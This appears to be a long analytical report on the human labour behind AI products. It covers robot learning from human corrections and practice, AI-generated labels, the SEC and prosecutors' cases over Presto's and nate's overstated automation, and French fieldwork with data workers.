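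*LIMO* (2025) trained a model in mathematical reasoning on 817 worked solutions, and the model outperformed others trained on more than 100,000. When the researchers sorted solutions into five levels of quality and trained a model on each level, the models' results closely followed the quality of the solutions.

Both experiments started with models that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. A few hundred examples probably can't teach a model mathematics, but they may teach it to use the mathematics it has already learned. That would explain why the result differs so much from the curves Hestness and colleagues measured, where models learned a task mainly from the labels and kept improving as more were added.

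A firm that wants a capable base model to answer in a certain style may therefore need only one careful team for a few weeks. That need would not easily explain a growing number of trainers, unless the firm keeps adding tasks that the base model can't do.

### Why copying an expert isn't enough

Language models usually answer a prompt in one go, but a robot has to act many times in a row, and each action changes what it sees next. The simplest way to train a robot is to record an expert doing the task and use the expert's actions as labels. According to Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, getting a robot to succeed half the time this way isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

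Experts rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one. A robot that grips a cup slightly too high is in a situation its training never covered, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from what it was trained on.

Suppose a robot makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and never recovers from it. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the time off course. A robot that recovered at once would average only 0.1 steps off course in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one. More demonstrations lower the rate of first mistakes, but they do little to teach recovery.

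Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner attempts the task, makes its own mistakes, and gets labels for the situations those mistakes lead to. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the loop. At first, the expert and the learner share control, with the expert's share set by a number β. The expert then labels each situation they reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones, and the loop repeats.

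Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. The Mario test shows that the expert need not be a person, as long as it can supply the right action.

DAgger is hard for a human expert, who has to say what to do at every moment without being in control. Robot researchers therefore often use a "human-gated" version, in which a person watches the robot and takes over only when it is failing, and those takeovers become the labels. A remote worker's correction of a drive-thru order is much the same kind of label.

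### Learning on the job

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) had a person correct a robot arm as it worked on four tasks, two in simulation and two in a laboratory. The tasks included fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. The person first demonstrated each task between 30 and 80 times. They then supervised the robot constantly and took over whenever they saw it get into difficulty, and together they completed every task.

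The researchers retrained the model over three rounds. Each round lasted until the person had supplied a third as many recorded steps as the original demonstrations contained. For gear fitting, which began with 30 demonstrations, each round took about as much human control as 10 more demonstrations would have.

Liu and colleagues raised the weight of the human corrections until they made up half of what the model learned from. If corrections were 10% of the recorded steps, each one would count five times as much as before. They gave no weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, because those actions had presumably prompted the person to step in. With this weighting, the robot's success rate without help was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than with the best existing methods. One of those methods also learned from corrections and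 received the same amount of human input in each round, so the difference came from how the researchers used the corrections.

The share of time under human control fell from round to round on all four tasks. In the gear task, the person took over often at first but very little by the third round. This is the clearest experimental case of human work during live service reducing the need for more of that work later.

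This doesn't yet save labour, though, because the person had to watch the robot the whole time. Human minutes per task would fall only if the robot worked faster. A company could truthfully report that its workers intervene less each month while still employing one worker per robot. Liu and colleagues also used only one operator for each task, and another operator might have been quicker or slower to step in.

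### Corrections and practice in π∗0.6

A robot can also learn from attempts that nobody corrects, as long as it gets feedback on which ones went well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of practice with human corrections in *π∗0.6*, a model from Physical Intelligence that controls a two-armed robot using camera images and a written instruction.

Their method, Recap, starts with demonstrations of a task. The robot then makes hundreds of attempts, some alone and some with an expert who can take over. People label each attempt a success or a failure. From these labels, a second model learns to predict from camera images how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. If an action leaves the robot closer to success than the prediction implied, the method marks it "positive", and otherwise "negative". Human corrections are always marked positive. The main model learns from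 both kinds of action, with the mark as part of its input. In use, it always receives the "positive" mark, which prompts it to act as it did in the positive examples.

The table shows how much of each kind of experience was used for four tasks. The last column compares successful completions per hour with those of a model that had only the earlier training and demonstrations.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Successes per hour |
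|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by half |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |

On the three tasks that used corrections, people corrected the robot in 38% to 51% of attempts. They must have controlled it for a smaller share of its working time, because the robot still controlled most of a corrected attempt. Failures fell by about half on the varied laundry and espresso tasks.

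Amin and colleagues didn't train the same task with and without corrections, so we can't tell how much of the gain on espresso came from human corrections and how much from practice. The T-shirt task shows that practice alone can work. In a fifth test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and it reached a 97% success rate. The main text credits this entirely to practice, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the result is poor evidence for the value of either practice or corrections.

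Amin and colleagues left corrections out of the T-shirt task because the robot had become nearly as fast as its trainers, who found it hard to correct. They also argue that taking control from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little for subtle qualities such as speed. In their view, corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. If they are right, a company with a learning robot should need fewer corrections over time, because the robot fails less often and people have less to teach it when it doesn't fail.

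The system also needed people while it practised, to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and to put the shirts and boxes back for the next one. Amin and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### Which tasks gained from people in 2026

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, come closest to separating the effect of corrections from that of practice. The team, mostly at the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four involved restocking a shop, and the other four were longer, taking three to five minutes. All the methods tested started from the same model, trained on 337 hours of human demonstrations.

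The team then trained one version of the model on about 60 robot-hours of work with human corrections, using human-gated DAgger. They trained another on practice without corrections, using Recap. The team's own method combined corrections and practice, including failed attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are success rates for the shop tasks. For the longer jobs, trained evaluators scored each stage.

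| Task | Demonstrations only | With corrections | With practice | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop restocking (average of four) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Brewing tea | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Making fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mixing a cocktail | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| All eight tasks | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

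Corrections and practice had equal averages but opposite results on individual tasks. Corrections raised the score for packing shoes by 0.20, made no difference for juice and slightly lowered the score for tea, while practice showed the reverse pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that human corrections vary too much and cover too few situations to help with long tasks, whereas a model that learns from outcomes can link a success to the early steps that made it possible. That fits the tea and juice results, but packing shoes is also a long task, and they don't explain why corrections worked so well there.

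If the comparison is unfair, it probably makes corrections look slightly worse, because the practice version had two rounds of 60 hours and the corrected version had one. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the 60 hours was under human control. The result for packing shoes is still hard to dismiss. On at least this one task in 2026, twice as much practice brought no improvement, while human corrections removed two thirds of the shortfall.

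With Physical Intelligence's next model, human work shifted partly to marking the robot's attempts. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on data that included attempts by earlier models, such as π∗0.6. It matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 on their own tasks and was faster at laundry and boxes. When the researchers left out the earlier models' attempts, performance fell on every task. People had graded attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and leaving out this kind of information also made the model worse.

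The researchers also taught the robot by talking to it. The new model couldn't load an air fryer from a single instruction, but it could when a person told it each step, such as "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train another model to give them. On five new tasks, the robot did about as well with that model's instructions as with a person's, and nobody had to control its arms to teach it. People still made a difference on unfamiliar tasks, but they could help by speaking, which was cheaper than controlling the arms.

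Other teams have used the same approach. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to humanoid robots in shops. An operator steps in only when the robot behaves erratically or fails.

### Replacing the human label

People may not need to label answers that a program can judge reliably. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google used a language model in place of human raters. They trained one summarising model on human ratings and another on the language model's ratings. Human judges then compared each with a model that had learned from demonstrations alone. The judges preferred the model trained on human ratings 73% of the time and the one trained on AI ratings 71% of the time, a difference too small to matter. But people had written the demonstrations that all three models started from, and people judged the results.

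The Chinese company DeepSeek removed more of the human input in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a base model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. A correct final answer earned a reward, and no person showed the model how to reason or rated its reasoning. On an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%.

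This version, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, which checking its answers would not penalise. For the released model, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand readable examples, and later used reward models for requests with no single right answer. Human judgement thus remained useful where answers had to be clear or helpful to people.

In the robot experiments, practice on folding shirts works like practice on mathematics, except that a person has to check the result, because no simple program can tell whether the collar is straight. How far a company can go without trainers may depend on how hard its results are to check. Software that reads invoices can automatically check that the items add up to the total. Drive-thru software can't check its orders this way, because only the driver knows whether the order is right. A company whose software can't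 check its own results has more reason to keep people involved, but also fewer ways to improve the software without them.

### What more labels add

Experiments that vary the amount of data show that its value depends heavily on how engineers use it. Ai and colleagues sorted human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and on all of them. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse when it had no information about quality. When each demonstration was labelled with its grade, the model kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell.

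Training four more models on the same demonstrations thus reversed the conclusion about whether more data helps. A company that reports "diminishing returns" from its trainers may be limited by its method rather than its data.

The variety of the data also mattered. Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, and in a separate test removed a random fifth. Removing the varied data made the model much worse at tasks it hadn't seen before, while removing the random fifth did far less harm. This agrees with *LIMA*'s finding about varied prompts, although the two studies used very different kinds of model.

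Liu and colleagues recorded more than 3,000 attempts by a robot at one simulated task, then kept only 500, discarding first those in which a person had intervened least. The model did as well as with the full set or better, and reached a 90% success rate in half the training time. Discarding the attempts with the most interventions didn't work nearly as well, which suggests that the useful data came largely from attempts where the person had needed to intervene.

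The AGIBOT experiment allows a rough estimate of how much more a correction is worth than an ordinary demonstration. The starting model was trained on 337 hours of demonstrations and scored 0.24 below perfect. Adding about 60 hours of corrected work, or 18% more data, cut that shortfall to 0.15, a reduction of more than a third. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, 18% more ordinary data would cut it by about 5%. Nobody has measured the exponent for these tasks, and the model also had more time to train, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that learning curves based on randomly chosen examples underestimate the value of corrections.

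They may also understate the value of the data a company already has. Before collecting any new data, Wang and colleagues trained their own method on 653 hours of stored data, made up of the original demonstrations, older models' attempts and 188 hours in which people had deliberately explored how the robot could fail. The score rose from 0.76 to 0.88, more than the 60 hours of corrections achieved. Methods that only copy good behaviour can't use recorded failures, which made up about a third of the stored data.

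Returns diminish within a single task. In the π∗0.6 experiments, one round of 300 attempts raised the success rate on T-shirts and shorts above 90%, and the second round mainly improved speed. With boxes, however, successes per hour fell after a first round of nearly 1,000 attempts and doubled only after the second, so an investor who judged the robot after one round would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't learning.

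### From the laboratory to a company

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the human input reached the model. Wang and colleagues measured this during an eight-hour run in which their robots produced 1,604 episodes of work. Every episode that entered the system in normal running reached training. Half were available within 41 seconds, and new versions of the model usually reached the robots within another 38 seconds.

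One warehouse robotics firm that uses Physical Intelligence's models says its robots pack real orders every day, and that people step in when the model has trouble. In a statement that Physical Intelligence published, the firm says this keeps orders correct while "continuously generating new data that improves the next model iteration". The experiments make that claim plausible, but the firm's customers would receive the same parcels if it never trained on the corrections. Checking the claim therefore takes evidence from inside the firm, such as records of what its workers did and what happened to their corrections.

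## Court and regulatory records on Presto and nate

Companies rarely publish records of what their workers did, but regulators and prosecutors can demand them. In US cases against the drive-thru company Presto and the founder of the shopping app nate, investigators obtained internal messages and figures on how often people did work that investors thought software was doing. Presto settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. The account of nate is weaker evidence because it rests on allegations, and the founder has pleaded not guilty.

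### One product name, two systems

For most of its history, Presto sold tablets that let restaurant customers pay at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with a listed shell company. It wanted investors to see it as an AI business, but it had no voice technology of its own that a drive-thru could use. According to the SEC's order, Presto licensed a system from Hi Auto, which supplies voice AI to restaurants, and sold it as Presto Voice. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology.

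Presto started building its own system in early 2022 and began installing it for new customers that September. It kept the Hi Auto units in service and continued adding them at its largest customer, so a success rate for "Presto Voice" could describe either system. In 2022, Presto told investors that the product completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at that customer's restaurants. The figures came from Hi Auto, and Presto had not checked them. Its executives knew that Hi Auto used human agents to some extent but did not know in detail how much. Even if accurate, the figures did not measure the performance of Presto's own software, which no restaurant used commercially until September 2022.

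In Presto's first in-house version, the software handled listening and speaking, but on every order a remote worker had to work out what the driver wanted to buy and enter it. The system had no component for this step, so its automation rate was zero by design, and corrections could not raise it until Presto added such a component.

Presto began testing a new version at a few restaurants in June 2023. Its software could complete some orders by itself, but workers still had to enter about 70% of orders. Most restaurants kept the first version until at least December. By June, workers had been typing in orders for nine months, and those orders could have served as training data for the new component. The SEC's order doesn't explain how Presto built that component. Presto's website mentions both its own language models and tools such as OpenAI's GPT, so some of the improvement may have come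 from a model that Presto bought rather than from the orders its workers entered.

There is little sign of progress after that first step. The SEC gives the same figure, about 70%, for the whole period from June to December 2023. The trade publication Restaurant Dive notes that in February 2024 Presto still reported human intervention at 70% or more for its most advanced version. Even a few drive-thrus would produce thousands of corrections in half a year, which should have been enough to show some effect if Presto was training on them, although the pilot covered few restaurants and a rounded figure could hide a slow improvement. In a list of risks for investors, Presto warned that it might be unable to "optimize the number of human agents" that the product required.

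### A 95% rate with a person on every order

Presto used "automated order completion" and "non-intervention" as two names for the same rate, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a worker in the Philippines typed in an entire order and nobody in the restaurant had to take over, Presto counted the order as free of intervention, so the rate could be 100% even if the product needed a person for every order.

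Even by this measure, Presto's own system did worse than investors had heard. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that its average non-intervention rate was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%. If the average also held at the pilot restaurants, staff there intervened in 15 of every 100 orders and remote workers entered about 70. Between 15% and 30% of orders would then have needed no help from either group, depending on how often both helped with the same order. That range is the best available estimate of the pilot version's automation rate.

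In January 2022, months before the first in-house units went into restaurants, one Presto executive wrote to others that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop, and could reach 95% or more. The next day, the same executive wrote that Presto would switch to its own system only "when we've nailed the HITL", meaning the humans in the loop. These messages suggest that Presto was relying on its workers to make the product accurate enough to sell.

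In October 2022, a senior Presto executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because "it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that the company was giving investors a figure above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns. Presto corrected its public statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

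In August 2023, Presto said its technology took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", as Gizmodo reported. Four months later, Presto corrected the claim, saying the technology took up to 95% "without any restaurant staff intervention".

Presto defended the measure on its website, arguing that restaurant operators want efficiency and don't care whether their supplier uses people to provide it. That argument is reasonable for restaurants, which save their own workers' time either way, but poor for investors, because Presto pays for every order a remote worker enters and gets more of those orders as it opens at more restaurants. One analyst covering Presto had assumed the rates accounted for any human intervention, and learned the extent of the remote work only from a November 2023 filing.

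That filing could still mislead, because it said "over 70%" of orders needed an agent and a reader would naturally have applied the figure to all of Presto's restaurants. A month later, Presto explained that the figure applied only to the few pilot locations. At most of the others, agents had to work on every order.

### Pure AI and the case for fewer interventions

In May 2024, Presto (2024) announced a live test of Pure AI, the version that relied on restaurant staff instead of remote workers for help. Interim chief executive Gee Lefevre argued that human agents had kept the system from learning by stepping in too early. He told Restaurant Business that the company had changed the software's confidence settings "to let it go further down the road".

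On an earnings call that month, Presto (2024) reported that "AI efficiency" at the first Pure AI test location had risen from around 50% to around 80%. Presto was also testing a version with agents on call, who joined an order only if a problem came up. Efficiency in that version rose from around 45% to 70%. Lefevre didn't define the term, but it probably meant the share of orders that the software completed without help.

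A looser threshold would raise that share at once, even if the software learned nothing. If the software were learning, the share would keep rising over the following weeks with the threshold unchanged and no increase in wrong orders. Presto gave one figure from before the change and one from after it, and no error rates. It had warned the test restaurants that Pure AI would probably do worse at first and then improve quickly. Weekly figures showing that pattern would have been good evidence of learning, but Presto did not publish any.

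The test with agents on call supports part of Lefevre's argument. Presto kept the agents but stopped them from stepping in early, and efficiency rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 30 when it removed them. Agents had apparently been taking over many orders that the software could have finished. But if the software could finish those orders as soon as the agents held back, it already had the ability, and early intervention had been hiding that ability rather than preventing the software from learning.

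The starting figures count slightly against Lefevre. At the end of 2023, the software was completing about 30% of pilot orders without an agent, yet the two tests started from 45% and 50%. The software may have improved while agents were still intervening early. But the test restaurants may have been easier than the earlier ones, or Presto may have changed how it counted.

Pure AI either saved labour or moved it, depending on whose workers one counts. The table shows how many of every 100 orders each group of workers had to help with.

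| Version | Remote workers | Restaurant staff |
|---|---|---|
| First in-house version | 100 | 15 |
| Pilot version, June to December 2023 | About 70 | 15 |
| Pure AI, one test location, May 2024 | 0 | About 20 |

The figure of 15 is Presto's average for all restaurants using its own technology in December 2023. The figure of 20 assumes that the software completed the other 80 orders alone.

On these figures, the number of orders needing human help at the test location fell from about 50 in 100 to about 20. But restaurant staff now handled all 20, a third more than the earlier average of 15, and would also have to deal with any mistakes that remote workers used to catch. Presto's cost for remote workers at that location fell to zero, while the restaurant may have ended up with more work than before. But Presto claimed in its announcement that Pure AI would reduce the need for staff to step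 in. This could be true if staff at the test location had previously been taking over more than 20 orders in 100.

Presto also planned to let restaurants use different modes at different times of day, including one in which agents took the orders and one in which they watched constantly. A "snooze" button would let restaurant staff take all orders themselves for a set period, such as 30 minutes during the rush. Presto's automation rate could therefore change from hour to hour without any change in the software. Leaving snoozed orders out of the calculation would also make the rate look better than it was.

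Lefevre told investors that gradually removing remote workers would improve margins and bring profit sooner. On the same call, Presto reported that quarterly spending on research and development had fallen 52% in a year, to $2.7 million, mainly because it had cut staff. Software can improve on a smaller research budget, but the cut makes it harder to attribute the removal of workers to a new investment in learning. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares that August, and in September the company filed to end its duty to report to the SEC, which left investors with little evidence of whether the early results lasted.

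### The allegations about nate

Albert Saniger founded nate in 2018 to simplify online shopping. A shopper who saw a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app, and nate would choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details, and confirm the purchase. Saniger told investors that AI carried out these steps.

In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced Saniger's indictment in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that nate claimed to automate purchases with AI, but that its automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard showing it, sometimes calling the data a "trade secret".

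If the allegations are correct, nate had tried to build the product it described. Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never completed purchases consistently. The contractors' work could in principle have helped train it, since each purchase demonstrated how to get through a checkout page. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), which began a parallel civil case, explains whether nate recorded those steps for training. The case is therefore a clear alleged example of people doing what a model couldn't, but it provides little evidence about whether training on their work could have made the model reliable.

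According to the SEC complaint, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 how often the automation failed and a person had to step in. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, looking only at "the automation piece" and assuming that users represented the whole world. He said the figure was above 99% for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. The fund invested $4 million that April.

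Before the fund invested, the same employee had bought something through the app. The purchase appeared to work, but that didn't show whether software or a person had completed it. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any later orders from them.

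By June 2021, the app had been open to the public for almost a year. That month nate closed a second funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. On 11 June, an employee who worked on automation messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". If that is right, public use had produced almost no automation, despite a steady supply of purchases made by hand.

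That autumn, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger allegedly had engineers write "bots", programs that follow a set path through a particular website. With the bots, according to the SEC, the app began to complete a significant portion of orders without manual work. The description "effectively zero" therefore fits the period before the bots better than the period after.

The bots reduced human work, but they were a poor substitute for the product investors had heard about. A bot could handle only the websites that engineers had prepared it for. Saniger had warned early investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or permanently changes its design. Engineers would therefore have to prepare bots for each new shop and keep repairing the bots for existing ones. This limit matters more here than the SEC's distinction between bots and AI, because a company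 that promises to buy "anything, anywhere" has to handle unfamiliar shops.

In June 2022, the technology news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on nate's use of AI. Saniger allegedly responded that nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payments risk, data labelling, reinforcement learning training and certain "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Data labelling and reinforcement learning training are training data collection, and handling edge cases is escalation. An investor would find all four uses reassuring, but couldn't check from outside how many purchases counted as edge cases. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

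Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. The court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court set a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger with papers in Spain. Its first conference was set for 26 June 2026. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

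### Misstatement as the offence

Neither case treats it as unlawful to have people do work that customers associate with software. Presto kept using remote workers after disclosing their role, and the SEC's order required only that it stop violating securities law. One of the provisions it violated, Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, prohibits obtaining money in a sale of securities through a false or misleading statement about something important to investors. Negligence is enough to violate this provision, so the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone at Presto intended to deceive. Presto had raised about $50 million in a private share sale at the time of its merger, and another $9.5 million in May 2023.

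The SEC objected to Presto calling Hi Auto's system "our technology", and that objection would stand even if the system had needed no workers. The agency also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate. The SEC (2025) imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and its efforts to correct the problem, and also took the company's poor finances into account.

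The SEC alleges that Saniger knew his statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth, which is a more serious allegation than carelessness. The central question will be what he told investors and what he knew at the time. The charges concern investors, although shoppers may have believed that a machine was buying their sneakers.

A company's legal liability therefore doesn't depend on whether its models learn. A company could tell investors that people enter every order and always will without breaking any rule, while one whose model improves every month could still commit fraud by claiming 95% automation when the true rate is 60%. A settlement or conviction is good evidence that a company overstated its automation at a certain time, but much weaker evidence of whether its workers were making the software better.

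### Which companies end up in these records

Documents like these are hard to replace as a measure of hidden labour. Without them, outsiders would have had little evidence to check Presto's figure of 95% or Saniger's of 93% to 97%. The internal figures are also unusually believable because people wrote them for colleagues who needed the truth, before they had a reason to prepare a defence. The records are still selective, since investigators quote the messages that support their case, and Presto's order is a text that both sides accepted to end a dispute.

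The greater danger is generalising from these cases. Investigators open a fraud case when they suspect somebody lied, so companies that are open about their workers don't appear. Suppose 100 AI companies rely on people for most of their tasks, and ten of them hide it. Fraud cases could involve at most those ten, and a reader who knew only the cases would conclude that such companies usually lie about it. Companies whose software works have less to hide, so the cases would be just as misleading about them.

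Hidden labour also plays little part in recent fraud cases against AI companies. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a ten-count indictment against the former chief executive and former finance chief of iLearningEngines, which marketed itself as an AI-driven education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a settled case the agency filed in August over a start-up's alleged misstatements about its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand.

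Some companies have also exaggerated their AI without hiring people to imitate it. Quinn Emanuel cites two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid fines of $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 for claiming AI abilities they didn't have. Private lawsuits are more common than government cases. Shareholders filed 16 AI-related class actions in the United States in 2025, up from seven in 2023, but that count doesn't show how many involved hidden workers.

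## Fieldwork with data workers and press reports on hidden labour

Fraud cases cover only companies that investigators suspect of lying. By talking to workers, sociologists and journalists can also study companies that nobody has accused of anything. But workers usually see only a small part of the system, and a reporter who repeats someone else's story can introduce errors without noticing.

### What platform workers told researchers in France

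Tubaro and colleagues, who divided this work into preparation, verification and impersonation, gathered their evidence in France in 2017 and 2018. They paid workers on Foule Factory, a French platform for small online tasks, to fill in a 25-minute questionnaire, and received 908 complete responses. For their paper on AI, they used the answers to one question, which asked workers to describe their last task. They invited 72 respondents to longer interviews, and spoke to 14 French people who worked on international platforms and three African workers on IsAHit. They also interviewed three clients and platform owners, and read the platforms' websites and press kits.

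They combined these sources because each has a weakness. AI companies understand the technology but are often unwilling or unable to disclose whom they use. Platforms have an incentive to impress clients and investors. Workers can describe a task in detail but often don't know its purpose.

Some workers had very little idea what their tasks were for. In one task, people found roads and tracks in photographs and recorded whether the surface was sand, pebbles or something else. Some thought this was for a video game, others for a census of racetracks. An unemployed 25-year-old circling tomatoes in pictures of salads couldn't see why anyone would want this, while a teacher who did the same task realised that it was for a nutrition app. Almost a fifth of respondents had removed names and other personal details from CVs, and one understood this as a way to prevent discrimination. But workers also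 had to tag where the details had been, so the researchers suspected that the task was training recruitment software to recognise how a CV is laid out.

The interviews with these workers produced no direct evidence of impersonation, because a person who picks out hotels for a stranger can't easily tell that the stranger thinks a machine is doing it. The evidence came instead from two people inside AI companies. One, a start-up founder in Paris, accused his competitors of sending all their work overseas and claimed that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence". The other, a student, had interned at a start-up selling luxury travel recommendations. The company told customers that its software worked out their tastes from social media. According to the intern, the company did no machine learning and outsourced everything to workers in Madagascar.

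The intern's account is stronger evidence than the founder's, because the intern described his own employer, while the founder had a commercial reason to discredit his rivals. Together, the two accounts make it likely that some French start-ups were doing this, but they can't show how many.

Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the investment firm MMC Ventures of more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe. The firm found evidence of AI that matched the companies' claims in about 60% of them. Newspapers reported that the other 40% did not use AI, but the firm may have missed AI that a company kept private. A company without AI may also be selling ordinary software, so the 40% is a poor estimate of how many companies used people to imitate AI.

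### What a worker can observe

Workers are well placed to notice whether their work has a deadline and whether someone is waiting for it. The French transcriber who corrected a virtual assistant could tell that no user was waiting, because the conversations she listened to had already ended. The operators at Julie Desk approved each scheduling email before it went out, so they could tell that a client was waiting. A researcher would therefore learn more by asking workers how soon an answer is due, and what happens if it is late, than by asking whether they "train AI".

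Data workers seldom see what happens to their labels. The transcriber had good reason to think engineers would use her corrections, but to confirm it she would have needed to see the training data for the next version of the model or the results of a test on new recordings.

The workers' workload is also a poor guide to whether the model is improving. Suppose a system handles 1,000 tasks a day and escalates 40% of them, or 400 cases, to workers. A year later it handles 2,000 a day and escalates 20%. The workers still get 400 cases, although the share of tasks that need a human has halved. If the software now finishes the easy cases by itself, those 400 will be harder than before, and the workers may sincerely report that the software has become worse.

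Interviews with these workers are likely to overstate the human role, because everyone interviewed works on the cases that the software hands over. Interviews with customers are likely to understate it. Neither group can supply the total number of tasks, which an outsider would need to calculate an automation rate.

### Permanent work or a passing stage

Tubaro and colleagues conclude that human work of this kind is a structural part of AI production and won't disappear when the technology matures. They give a separate reason for each role. Preparation continues because the world keeps changing and companies keep entering new markets. A voice assistant sold in France, for example, has to learn French accents and the names of French cities and celebrities. Verification continues because somebody has to check the output, whatever the training method. Impersonation continues because algorithms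 sometimes fail, and because people somewhere will do some tasks for less than the software costs.

They say this holds only while AI depends on learning from data, as it does now, and while investors keep paying for it. The work also needn't be tiny tasks on platforms, since outsourcing firms employ people to do much of it.

Many technologists have instead expected software to eventually produce and label its own data. The study offers some support for this view. By 2019, computers could distinguish a dog from another animal well enough that clients wanted people for finer work, such as outlining every object in a street scene to the pixel. Software had taken over part of that work too. Some tools drew a rough outline for the worker to adjust, while others learned from a batch of human labels and then labelled the remaining images.

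Companies have since automated more of the labelling. Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) describes how engineers trained a new model for the company's checkout-free shops. They selected the most difficult shopping trips, which algorithms then labelled automatically with "minimal manual intervention". In experiments, AI ratings have also replaced human ones with almost no loss of quality.

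The two views can both be true, because one concerns the whole industry and the other concerns a single task. The research firm Cognilytica estimated the market for producing and labelling data at more than $500 million in 2018, and expected it to reach $1.2 billion by 2023. Spending can grow while every existing product needs less human work each year, as long as companies keep starting new products and attempting harder tasks.

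The French fieldwork can't show whether any particular company came to need fewer people, because the researchers didn't follow companies over time. They also started out expecting the work to be structural, and openly described this as a starting point that the evidence could revise, not a hypothesis to test. Their interviews predate language models that can follow instructions well enough to rate one another's answers, so the balance between human and automatic labelling has probably changed a good deal since.

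Of the three roles, verification seems most likely to be permanent. However good a model becomes, somebody has to check whether it still works after the menu or the slang has changed. But the number of people needed can stay small as the number of customers grows, because a random sample of a given size measures the error rate about as well for ten million tasks as for ten thousand.

The case for impersonation is weaker because it depends on people costing less than software, an advantage that shrinks whenever the software gets cheaper. People may always cost less for some task, but that is no reason to expect any given company to keep its workers.

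### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods from a shop without stopping to pay. Shoppers identify themselves at the entrance, for example with an app or a bank card. Cameras and shelf sensors track what they pick up and put back, and the system charges them after they leave. Amazon introduced it in 2016 for its Amazon Go convenience stores and extended it to its Amazon Fresh supermarkets in 2020.

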